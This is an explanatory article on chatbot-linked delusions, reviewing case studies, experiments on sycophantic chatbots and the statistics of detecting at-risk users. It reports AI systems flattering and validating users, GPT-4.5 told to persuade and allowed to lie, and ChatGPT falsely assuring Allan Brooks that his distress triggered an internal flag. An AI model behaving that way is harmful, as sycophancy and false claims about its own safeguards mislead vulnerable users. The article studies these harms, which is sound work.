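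Even the best evidence on timing is more about the chatbot than the user. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and in most of the Human Line reports, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and it introduced memory across conversations the same month. The number of users was also growing throughout. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that this kind of evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

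### What about habits of thought?

The table lists the measure in each study that comes closest to a cognitive trait.

| Study | Affected people or conversations | Comparison | Closest measure to a cognitive trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck and Maheux | 241 users at elevated psychosis risk | 605 users at lower risk | Questionnaire on recent psychosis-like experiences |
| Bergson and colleagues | 28 patients | 17 harmless users and 28 patients with delusions about AI | None |
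| Danish records | 38 patients | None | None |
| Morrin and colleagues | 185 reports | None | None |
| Moore and colleagues | 19 people | None | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations from 1.5 million | Conversations with lower ratings | None |
| Pierre and colleagues | One patient | None | Her own mention of "magical thinking" |

Some published lists of risk factors include cognitive biases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of cases and commentaries, lists people with aberrant salience or a bias against disconfirmatory evidence as vulnerable. That entry comes from an expert commentary, which describes at-risk people in general rather than tested patients. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots with simulated users.

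Pierre and colleagues suggest some traits that would be easy to measure. One is schizotypy, and another is receptivity to "pseudo-profound bullshit", the tendency to be impressed by statements that sound deep but mean nothing. People who score high on it might be especially impressed by assurances like the one ChatGPT gave their patient, that she was "at the edge of something". A third is a willingness to suspend disbelief or engage in speculative fantasy. Their patient encouraged ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy", so she at least partly invited the kind of answer she got.

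Her case also shows that technical knowledge does not always protect people. She had worked with language models in her studies and her job, though not with chatbots, and had a firm understanding of how they work, yet she still believed the system's answers. Pierre and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, and that may hold on average.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured any of these traits in advance and then followed chatbot users to see who became deluded. One obstacle is that such delusions are rare. If one user in 10,000 developed a delusion each year (an invented rate), researchers would need to follow half a million people for a year to see 50 cases. They could study far fewer by recruiting people already at high risk of psychosis, or by counting smaller changes in belief, although a trait that predicts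 small changes may not predict delusions.

A quicker option would be to compare the reasoning test scores of people who became deluded with those of equally heavy users of the same chatbot who didn't. Support groups and hospitals already know people who could take part. Researchers would have to wait until the affected group had recovered, because psychosis can lower scores on such tests. Even then, any difference might be a lasting effect of the illness.

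## Do experiments find that some people are swayed more than others?

Researchers can study susceptibility without waiting for anyone to become deluded by running a moderation test, a randomized experiment that checks whether an agreeable chatbot has a larger effect on people with more of a trait. Several teams have run experiments with flattering or misleading chatbots since 2025. They designed most of them to measure average effects and examined traits as a secondary question, which matters a great deal when interpreting the results.

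### Why a moderation test needs so many people

Suppose *N* people take part, half with each chatbot, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. The experimenter estimates the average effect by subtracting one group's mean from the other's. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in that estimate, is:

standard error of the average effect = σ × √(2/N + 2/N) = 2σ/√N

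To test a trait, the experimenter divides each group into high and low scorers, which leaves four groups of *N*/4. The estimate is now the chatbot's effect on high scorers minus its effect on low scorers, and all four means contribute error:

standard error of the interaction = σ × √(4/N + 4/N + 4/N + 4/N) = 4σ/√N

The error has doubled. Because error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, restoring the original precision takes four times as many people.

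Interactions also tend to be smaller than average effects. If sycophancy adds 12.5 points of confidence for high scorers and 7.5 for low scorers, the average effect is 10 points and the interaction is 5. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and halving its size quadruples the number again, so the moderation test needs sixteen times the sample. An experimenter needs about 125 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation, and about 2,000 for an interaction half that size.

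Using everyone's exact score instead of a high-low split lowers the factor from sixteen to about ten, provided that scores follow a bell curve and the trait's influence rises steadily with the score. An unreliable test raises the factor. With a reliability of 0.3, the invented figure used earlier for the beads task, the experimenter would need more than three times as many people as with a perfectly reliable test.

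### Flattery about quarrels and politics

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, such as a man who shared news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

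Participants who got approval rated themselves more in the right than those who got disapproval, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and by 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends. But Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap therefore combines the effects of approval and disapproval, and some of it may come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty.

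An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the most detail on traits. It covers one of the imagined-quarrel experiments and the live one. The researchers tested whether sycophancy's effect varied with age, gender, race, attitudes toward AI, knowledge and use of AI, and five personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. Only one interaction survived the correction for multiple tests. In the imagined quarrels, sycophancy did more to convince people they were in the right if they had a positive attitude toward AI. The interaction was not significant in the live experiment.

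The other apparent differences look like chance. The published corrections imply 21 or 22 tests for each of six outcomes in each experiment, or about 260 altogether. If no trait mattered, about 13 of them should still be significant at the usual 5% level, and Cheng and colleagues found 12.

Attitude toward AI may be an exception. In both experiments, willingness to make amends fell by about 0.2 points more after a sycophantic reply for each extra point of liking for AI. Neither result was statistically significant after correction, but finding the same effect in two separate samples makes chance a less likely explanation. However, participants rated their attitude toward AI after the conversation, so those swayed by the chatbot may have rated AI more highly as a result.

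In the remaining experiment, 801 people read advice labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser objective, which resembles the association Sharma and colleagues found between treating Claude as an authority and signs of distorted beliefs. But timing also complicates this finding, because participants judged the adviser's objectivity after reading its advice. Their judgment was therefore a reaction to a particular reply rather than a trait they brought with them.

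#### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people and found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their political opinions more extreme and more certain. Conversations with a disagreeable chatbot did the reverse. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

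*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, each with a chatbot that had been told to validate their views, told to question them, or given no special instructions. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the third, with 1,183 people, some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed.

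One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinion, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, in which the choice of examples seemed to do more harm than praise did. The results also suggest measuring how often people ask what a chatbot has left out. If slanted evidence is what changes minds, that habit may matter more than how much they like compliments. However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models, without special instructions, had no effect on attitudes in these experiments.

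#### Three weeks of advice

In the longest of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group became more inclined to take personal questions to the chatbot instead of to friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

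In tests the researchers had planned in advance, these effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI. In a separate single-conversation study, how close people were to the friend or relative they would normally ask for advice also made no difference. These results are relevant to the popular idea that chatbots mainly affect lonely people, although having weak social ties is not the same as feeling lonely.

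The table gives rough estimates of how much such null results can rule out, calculated from the published effects and sample sizes. The estimates assume that a trait divides participants into equal halves, that the interaction is half as large as the average effect, and that no correction is made for multiple tests.

| Experiment and outcome | Average effect in standard deviations | Chance of detecting the interaction |
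|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat: feeling in the right | 0.63 | About 60% |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat: willingness to make amends | 0.26 | About 15% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks: social satisfaction | 0.20 | About 10% |

An interaction of this size is not trivial, since sycophancy would affect one half of participants 1.7 times as much as the other half. Most of these tests would probably have missed it, though they are better at ruling out extreme differences. If the entire effect on social satisfaction had come from the half of participants with weaker social ties, Ibrahim and colleagues would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting this difference.

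### Does experience with AI protect people?

The clearest difference between users in a 2026 experiment on decisions was related to how often they use AI. Conlon and Schwardmann gave each participant ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The standard chatbot raised 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

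A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened this convergence but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users did (p = 0.02). This fits the researchers' suggestion that users who expect flattery discount it, but participants were not assigned how often to use AI, so frequent users could also differ in education or in how they approach such decisions. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, frequency of use made no difference to how supportive people found the chatbot, but that study did not measure what they decided.

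If experience protects people, the heavy users in the case reports are an exception, since they had more of it than almost anyone. People may learn to discount flattery only when they find out whether the advice was good. They soon find out whether a chatbot's spreadsheet formula works, but they may never be able to check its answer about whether a dead brother has left a message.

### Who gives in to a chatbot that is wrong?

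In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if both were the same size. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

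In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to lie. The first two involved 123 and 128 students, and the fifth question was one the student was unsure about. The third involved 420 students, about half of whom talked to the chatbot while the others saw only a one-line hint. This time, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how many of the students who talked to the chatbot adopted its answer to the fifth question.

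| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Chatbot previously always right | Chatbot previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure of the answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: unsure of the answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, 48% of students gave up a correct answer they had been confident about when a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row urged them to. The difference between 48% and 38% is not significant, so the chatbot's record had no detectable effect unless somebody told students about it. Trust was high from the first conversation, and only evidence of errors lowered it.

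The fourth experiment included 386 adults recruited online, some of whom served as advisers. Those seeking advice ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. They all got feedback, and a good record helped GPT-5 but made no significant difference for the human advisers.

#### A questionnaire on persuadability

Students in the first three experiments also completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a questionnaire whose ten subscales measure traits associated with being easy to persuade in other settings. Within each experiment, the total score was only weakly and inconsistently related to how often the chatbot succeeded. When Jones and colleagues pooled all three, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with 3.9 percentage points more persuasion. The estimates were similar across experiments, so the inconsistency probably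 reflects small samples.

The relationship is still small. Students one standard deviation above average gave in about 8 percentage points more often than those one standard deviation below. Circumstances mattered far more. In the third experiment, telling students the correct answers cut the inaccurate chatbot's success rate from 48% to 21%. Across the first three experiments, conversations changed 84% of the answers students were unsure of, but only 42% of those they were sure of and right about.

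Of the ten subscales, need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thought, was most clearly related to how much students were swayed. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on it were persuaded 3.9 points less on average, and their confidence shifted 3.6 points less. After correction for testing ten subscales, the confidence result remained significant (p = 0.009), but the persuasion result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Students who liked advertising more, or who were less inclined to think before acting, also seemed somewhat easier to persuade, but neither result was significant after correction.

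Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers in those subjects but were no better at resisting the chatbot, and in probability they were slightly worse. Pierre and colleagues' patient, who understood how language models work but believed ChatGPT anyway, fits this pattern.

Treating the questionnaire as a predictor has two problems. Students filled it in after the conversations, when some had just learned that a chatbot had misled them several times, and this could have changed how persuadable they thought they were. The analysis also covers only questions on which the adviser disagreed with the student, so it can't separate people who are easy to persuade from people who readily change their answers when asked again.

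The chatbot also argued against what the student believed, which is close to the opposite of sycophancy. Someone who enjoys hard thinking can look for flaws in an opposing argument, but a sycophantic chatbot doesn't offer one. Jones and colleagues' result therefore supports the idea that need for cognition protects people from being argued out of a correct belief, but leaves open whether it keeps them from convincing themselves of something false with a chatbot's help.

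Chatbots that complimented the participant in their first message had about 2.5 times the odds of success as those that didn't, even after Jones and colleagues accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. The study didn't randomize the compliments, so flattery may not have caused the difference.

#### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Jones and colleagues cite *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories through conversations with a language model. Some people who hold such beliefs evidently respond to contrary evidence, at least when a chatbot presents it patiently and in detail.

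People could be susceptible in two ways. Those who give every reply too much weight should be as easy to correct as to mislead. Those who resist disconfirming evidence should be easy to encourage in a false belief but hard to correct. An experimenter could tell these groups apart by having the same people talk to a chatbot that supports a false belief and, some weeks later, to one that argues against another false belief. A persuadability questionnaire might identify the first group but would probably miss the second.

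### Many people slightly, or a few people a lot?

The average effects show that sycophancy affects more than a tiny minority. Nobody can move more than six points on a seven-point scale, so for the average in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment to differ by 1.04 points, the choice of chatbot must have changed the ratings of at least 17% of participants, and of more if they moved less than six points each. In the imagined quarrels, the minimum was 34%. This supports Cheng and colleagues' view that almost anyone can be susceptible to some degree, without relying on their weak tests of individual traits.

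The same arithmetic shows how easily such an experiment could miss a small, very vulnerable group. Suppose 1% of people are so susceptible that a sycophantic chatbot moves them the whole length of the scale. A group of 400 would include about four of them, and together they would raise the group's average by 0.06 points, too little for anyone to notice. So the effects on ordinary opinions are probably widespread, and the differences between people could be modest or fairly large, but these experiments provide almost no evidence about a rare group at the extreme.

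These effects are far milder than delusions, and a volunteer who becomes a point more self-righteous has not begun to lose touch with reality. Most of the experiments measured opinions minutes after a short conversation, and the beliefs were ordinary ones, such as that one behaved well in a quarrel or that the country needs stricter gun laws.

Ibrahim and colleagues' longer study gives some reason to doubt that such changes simply build up. People were no more certain of their own views with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, and their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot also didn't make people rate themselves more favorably against the average person, an effect Rathje and colleagues had found after brief conversations. People did increasingly feel that the chatbot understood them. If that feeling matters for delusions, it probably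 does so through attachment and reliance rather than steadily rising confidence. But the chatbot in this study kept no memory between conversations, so it couldn't elaborate on a person's ideas from one day to another, as it would in the amplification spiral that Augustin and colleagues describe.

### An experiment on delusion-prone users

Jones, Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues did not test delusion-proneness, schizotypy or paranoia, so their experiments can't confirm or refute the idea that habits linked to delusions make people more vulnerable to sycophancy. An experiment to test this idea would combine features of theirs with a different way of recruiting people.

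The experimenters would give the PDI to a large group of adults well before anyone talked to a chatbot, then invite the quarter with the highest scores and the quarter with the lowest. This would make the trait difference between the groups much larger. If the average effect were half a standard deviation and the interaction between the upper and lower halves of the population were half that size, about 800 participants would be enough, instead of 2,000. Adding some people with middling scores would help show whether risk rises smoothly or jumps at some point, which comparing only the highest and lowest scorers can't show.

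All participants would also take tests of general ability and analytic thinking, since either could explain a difference between the groups. They would then choose an idea they found plausible but unproven and rate their confidence in it. Over several weeks, half of each group would discuss the idea with a sycophantic chatbot and half with a neutral one. Both chatbots would use the same model with its memory turned on. The experimenters would measure confidence again at the end and a month later, and record whether people had added new claims to the original idea.

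If people with high PDI scores are more susceptible, the gap between the two chatbots should be larger among them than among low scorers. The experimenters could also compare how much changes in confidence varied from person to person with each chatbot. A wider spread with the sycophantic one would suggest that it affects some people more than others, even if PDI scores did not predict which ones.

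Safety would limit which ideas an experiment could test. Cheng and colleagues used low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people, and told them afterward what the chatbot had been instructed to do. Experiments with delusion-prone volunteers would need more precautions, such as excluding anyone with a history of psychosis, avoiding ideas about persecution, and having a clinician read the conversations as they happened. Those precautions would exclude some of the people and topics of most interest, so a null result would be less informative than a positive one.

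## Could a chatbot identify at-risk users without mostly flagging the wrong people?

Researchers can measure volunteers' delusion-proneness with a questionnaire before an experiment, but a chatbot company usually has to identify vulnerable users from what they type and when. Serious cases are also rare, so even a very accurate detector could mostly flag people who are fine.

### Traits, states and future harm

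A company could try to detect a lasting trait, a current state or a future harm, and each needs different evidence.

| Target | Example | What the company can observe | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | High delusion-proneness | Recurring themes and ways of arguing, if it keeps a record across conversations | A score on the PDI or the beads task |
| Current state | Mania this week | Messages at four in the morning, hours without a break, a sudden rise in use, grandiose or incoherent text | Tone of voice, drug use the person doesn't mention, what the family has noticed |
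| Future harm | A new delusion within a year | Only earlier signs that may go with it | The outcome, unless the person comes back and describes it |

A chatbot that can identify users in a manic episode may not be able to identify delusion-prone users or predict who will be harmed. Someone in a manic episode may not be delusion-prone at other times, and a delusion-prone person may use a chatbot for years without harm. A chatbot could ask users to do the beads task, but healthy people's scores are too unreliable and too weakly related to delusion-proneness to be worth collecting.

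A user's earlier chats give a company more evidence about risk than a single conversation does. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about worrying content in a person's earlier chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern comes up. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could make a later, harmless conversation look suspicious. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not psychosis.

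### Why rare conditions produce false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a detector flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition, and it depends on how common the condition is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

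OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. If that is right, a million weekly users include 700 such people. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, which would be excellent for a psychiatric screening test:

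| | Shows signs | Shows no signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 19,986 | 20,616 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 979,314 | 979,384 |

At a specificity of 98%, only about 3% of the flags are correct. Raising the specificity to 99.9% reduces the false alarms to about 1,000 and makes 39% of the flags correct. Getting half of them correct takes a specificity of about 99.94%. Improving the sensitivity hardly helps, because a detector that found all 700 at-risk people would still raise 19,986 false alarms at a specificity of 98%.

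False flags also accumulate when a detector checks every user each week. If it wrongly flagged a random 2% of healthy users each week, about 65% of all healthy users would be flagged at least once within a year. The real share would be lower because the same people would tend to be flagged repeatedly.

Predicting future harm is harder still. Nobody knows how often chatbot users develop delusions, partly because, as Augustin and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many heavy users stay well. At the invented rate of one user in 10,000 a year, 100 users in a million would be affected. A detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 90 of them and wrongly flag 19,998 others, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be right. A forecast is also unlikely to be as accurate as a judgment about someone's present condition.

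### What has OpenAI published about its detector?

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its 2025 estimate, saying that to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, "we have to tolerate some false positives". It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, but gives no sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value for its detector. It also warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers considerably.

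If 0.07% is the share of users the system flagged, it wrongly flagged at most about 0.07% of healthy users, so its specificity must be above 99.9%. Most of its flags could still be wrong. If only 0.02% of users really showed signs and the system caught 90% of them, the correct flags would amount to 0.018% of users, or about a quarter of all flags. OpenAI hasn't explained whether it corrected its estimate for such errors.

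OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) doesn't include a newer estimate for psychosis and mania, and the company doesn't appear to have published one elsewhere as of December 2026. With about 900 million weekly users, a screen with 98% specificity would wrongly flag about 18 million people a week.

A chatbot's description of its own monitoring isn't reliable. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT replied that his distress "automatically triggers" an internal flag. Adler counts this among several false promises. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators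 were at first looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and weren't searching conversations for psychological distress.

### Inferring a mental state from text

Language models can recognize delusional messages to some extent, but human readers often disagreed with the models' labels in the chat-log studies by Moore and colleagues and by Mehta and colleagues.

Those results come from people who had already been deluded and who often wrote about their delusions. OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of messages from ordinary users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so even a much lower error rate would produce mostly false alarms. A model that mislabeled one harmless message in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms for every message that showed such signs.

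The human readers can be wrong too. Clinicians often disagreed at first about whether the Human Line Project's reports described delusions. Clinicians working with OpenAI agreed on whether a chatbot's reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases, though that seems easier to judge. A model trained on such judgments learns the clinicians' disagreements as well as their expertise.

Researchers have built tools that score delusional language, such as the DelusionScore classifier, but a text's score isn't a diagnosis of its writer. Someone could write one delusional message because of a high fever, or express odd beliefs for decades without ever being ill. To find out whether a language model can infer a trait such as delusion-proneness, researchers would need to compare its ratings with PDI scores from the same people. The studies of affected users' chat logs didn't collect PDI scores.

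Patterns of use are easier to measure than the meaning of what users write, but they don't separate people well. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 53 of the 113 young adults who used chatbots several times a day (47%) had an elevated score on the PQ-B, a psychosis-risk questionnaire, compared with 29% of all the AI users surveyed. But flagging only these frequent users would have missed 188 of the 241 people with elevated scores. Flagging users with sessions longer than 30 minutes would have been right 34% of the time, barely better than choosing users at random.

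### How well do clinical questionnaires predict psychosis?

Questionnaires have an advantage over chat logs because all respondents answer direct questions about the relevant experiences. If questionnaires predict poorly, a detector that relies on what people happen to mention is unlikely to do better without other information.

The PQ-16, a relative of the PQ-B, has 16 true-or-false items and a usual cutoff of six "true" answers. *Evaluating the Prodromal Questionnaire-16 for Screening and Prediction of Psychosis* (Basic, Begeer and Ziermans, 2026) reports that its sensitivity and specificity were both 87% against a clinical interview among people seeking help. *Neurophysiology for Detection of High Risk for Psychosis* reports a positive predictive value of 44% from the same validation. Together, these figures imply that about one person in ten in that sample was at high risk.

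Basic and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of the general population would meet the criteria for clinical high risk. At a prevalence of 2%, the PQ-16's positive predictive value falls from 44% to 12%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

These figures may not stay the same. *Cortical Complexity in People at Ultra-High-Risk for Psychosis Moderated by Childhood Trauma* reports lower figures for the PQ-16 among Chinese college students, and *Early Detection of Ultra High Risk for Psychosis*, a Norwegian study, cites a low specificity for the PQ-B. The last column of the table shows what each set of figures would mean in a population where 2% of people are at clinical high risk.

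| Questionnaire | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQ-16, people seeking help | 87% | 87% | 12% |
| PQ-16, Chinese students | 68% | 73% | 5% |
| PQ-B, figures cited in Norway | 89% | 58% | 4% |

*Screening the Community for Individuals at Clinical High Risk (CHR) for Psychosis* tested the PQ-16 on young adults in São Paulo who weren't seeking help. The PQ-16's area under the curve was 0.713, so a randomly chosen person at high risk would outscore a randomly chosen comparison participant about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

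Most people at clinical high risk don't develop psychosis. Basic and colleagues cite a rate of 20% to 30% within three years, and *Longitudinal and cross-sectional validation of the WERCAP screen for assessing psychosis risk* gives a range of 15% to 30%. So if 100 people from the general population scored above the PQ-16 cutoff, about 12 would be at clinical high risk, and perhaps three would develop psychosis within three years. Three may be an overestimate, because the 20% to 30% rate comes from people clinicians had already identified as high-risk, often after they sought help. A chatbot would play a part in only some of those cases.

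Basic and colleagues also followed 361 autistic adults for a year. Five reported a new diagnosis on the schizophrenia spectrum, and all five were among the 158 who had scored above the cutoff. A low score was therefore reassuring, but only 3.2% of those with high scores reported a diagnosis. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five cases and the diagnoses were self-reported.

The same study shows why a company shouldn't judge a detector by its overall accuracy. One of the statistical models was 98.6% accurate and had a sensitivity of zero. It predicted that nobody would develop psychosis, which was correct for 356 of the 361 people.

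### Unreliable measures make weaker predictions

Suppose that delusion-proneness really does correlate at 0.40 with how far a chatbot strengthens someone's false beliefs. A language model infers the trait from a conversation with a reliability of 0.5, and researchers measure the change in belief with a reliability of 0.8. By the formula for unreliable tests used earlier for the beads task:

observed correlation = 0.40 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.25

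Suppose the company flags the tenth of users with the highest inferred scores. If both measures follow bell curves, about 19% of the flagged users will also be in the top tenth for measured change in belief. That share would be 27% with perfectly reliable measures and 10% with random flags. The trait helps identify these users, but more than four in five flags are wrong, even though a top-tenth change in belief is far more common than psychosis.

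A company can reduce random error by using more text. If one conversation gives a reliability of 0.5, standard test theory predicts that four similar conversations would give 0.8, which would raise the observed correlation to 0.32. But more text doesn't correct an error that recurs in every conversation. A novelist who spends a year writing about a persecuted narrator could receive a consistent score for paranoia that doesn't reflect her own beliefs.

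### Who would get a false flag?

Fiction writers and role-players are an obvious group that a chatbot might wrongly flag, because a character's delusion can look exactly like a user's. Ignoring everything labeled as fiction would be risky, though, because a patient described by Pierre and colleagues asked for magical realism while her delusion was forming.

A detector could also flag people with unusual spiritual beliefs. Hinterbuchinger, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Psychotic-like experiences in non-clinical subgroups with and without specific beliefs*, gave the PQ-16 to 43 people interested in esotericism, 41 with religious beliefs and 75 skeptics. They recruited participants mainly at an esoteric fair, after Catholic services and at meetings of a skeptics' society in Austria. The esoteric group averaged 6.86, above the usual cutoff of six, while the religious group averaged 3.38 and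 the skeptics 3.43. The esoteric group had about five times the odds of reporting that they had sensed an unseen person or force nearby. But its members found their experiences no more distressing than the other groups did. Nobody interviewed the participants, so it isn't clear how many high scores reflected early symptoms and how many reflected beliefs that are normal in that subculture.

The Catholics' low scores suggest that conventional religious belief needn't cause false alarms on a questionnaire. A text detector might do worse with religious users, since someone who writes that God answered her prayer could mean anything from feeling at peace to hearing a voice.

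Autistic users may also be falsely flagged. In Basic and colleagues' full sample of 1,686 autistic people, 34.1% scored above the PQ-16 cutoff. The most common experiences were sudden distraction by distant sounds (50.9%) and thoughts so strong that people could almost hear them (44.8%). Only 6.1% had seen a face change before their eyes. Basic and colleagues suggest that many of the high scores reflect autistic ways of perceiving and thinking rather than emerging psychosis. But autistic people have a higher risk of psychosis, so a company couldn't solve the problem by excluding them from screening.

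Some suspicions are justified, and a detector can't check whether a woman's former husband is following her or whether an employee's managers are reading his messages. People whose suspicions are true may sound frightened, sleep badly and return to the subject night after night, the same signs a detector would look for in someone with a persecutory delusion.

Other kinds of distress could cause many more false positives. *Psychotic-Like Experiences*, a review of screening tools, describes a questionnaire that distinguished psychiatric outpatients from healthy people with a specificity of 91%. Its six-item subscale for distinguishing people with psychosis, or at high risk of it, from other outpatients had a specificity of only 39%, so it would wrongly flag 61% of outpatients with other diagnoses. If developers tested a chatbot detector only against conversations that showed no distress, it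 could look much more accurate than it was.

People who write in a second language, or in a dialect that was rare in the detector's training data, might seem disorganized even when they are coherent. This is worth checking because a PQ-16 cutoff of nine worked better than the usual six in the research on Chinese students. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether its detector makes more mistakes with some languages or dialects than with others.

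### Who would it miss?

A company might ask users about their psychiatric history or look for mentions of it. Both methods would tend to miss catalyst cases and people in an undiagnosed first psychotic episode.

A history of psychosis would be a poor way to decide which patients shouldn't use a chatbot. In the hospital records that Bergson and colleagues studied, flagging everyone with an earlier psychotic episode would have identified 11 of the 28 patients whose chatbot use made their psychosis worse, but also 14 of the 17 whose use was harmless. Flagging everyone with an earlier psychiatric hospitalization would have identified 16 of the 28, but also 14 of the 17. Everyone in that comparison had a psychotic disorder, so a history of psychosis could still help to distinguish patients from the general public.

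A detector would miss other people because their delusions resemble ordinary work. Brooks believed he had discovered critical internet vulnerabilities, and a security engineer could easily write a message about such a discovery. A detector could also miss people who spread their conversations across several accounts or companies.

Users may still tell a chatbot about beliefs that nobody else has heard. Augustin and colleagues advise clinicians to ask patients whether they have told a chatbot things they haven't told other people. If someone hides a delusion from family and doctors, the chat log could be the earliest record of it.

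### When are false alarms acceptable?

A flag that is right 3% of the time can still be useful, because the people it identifies are about 44 times as likely as the average user to show signs of psychosis or mania. Whether it is useful enough depends on what the company does next. There are about 32 false alarms for every correct flag, so a response is worthwhile if it helps a person in trouble more than about 32 times as much as it harms someone who is fine. A gentler tone or a suggestion to take a break could meet that threshold. Locking the account or telling a relative probably wouldn't, especially since being treated as mentally ill can do harm.

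More serious responses call for a second check. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative when a user may be at risk of self-harm. If the automated system flags a conversation, trained staff review it before anyone receives an alert. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, and concedes that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

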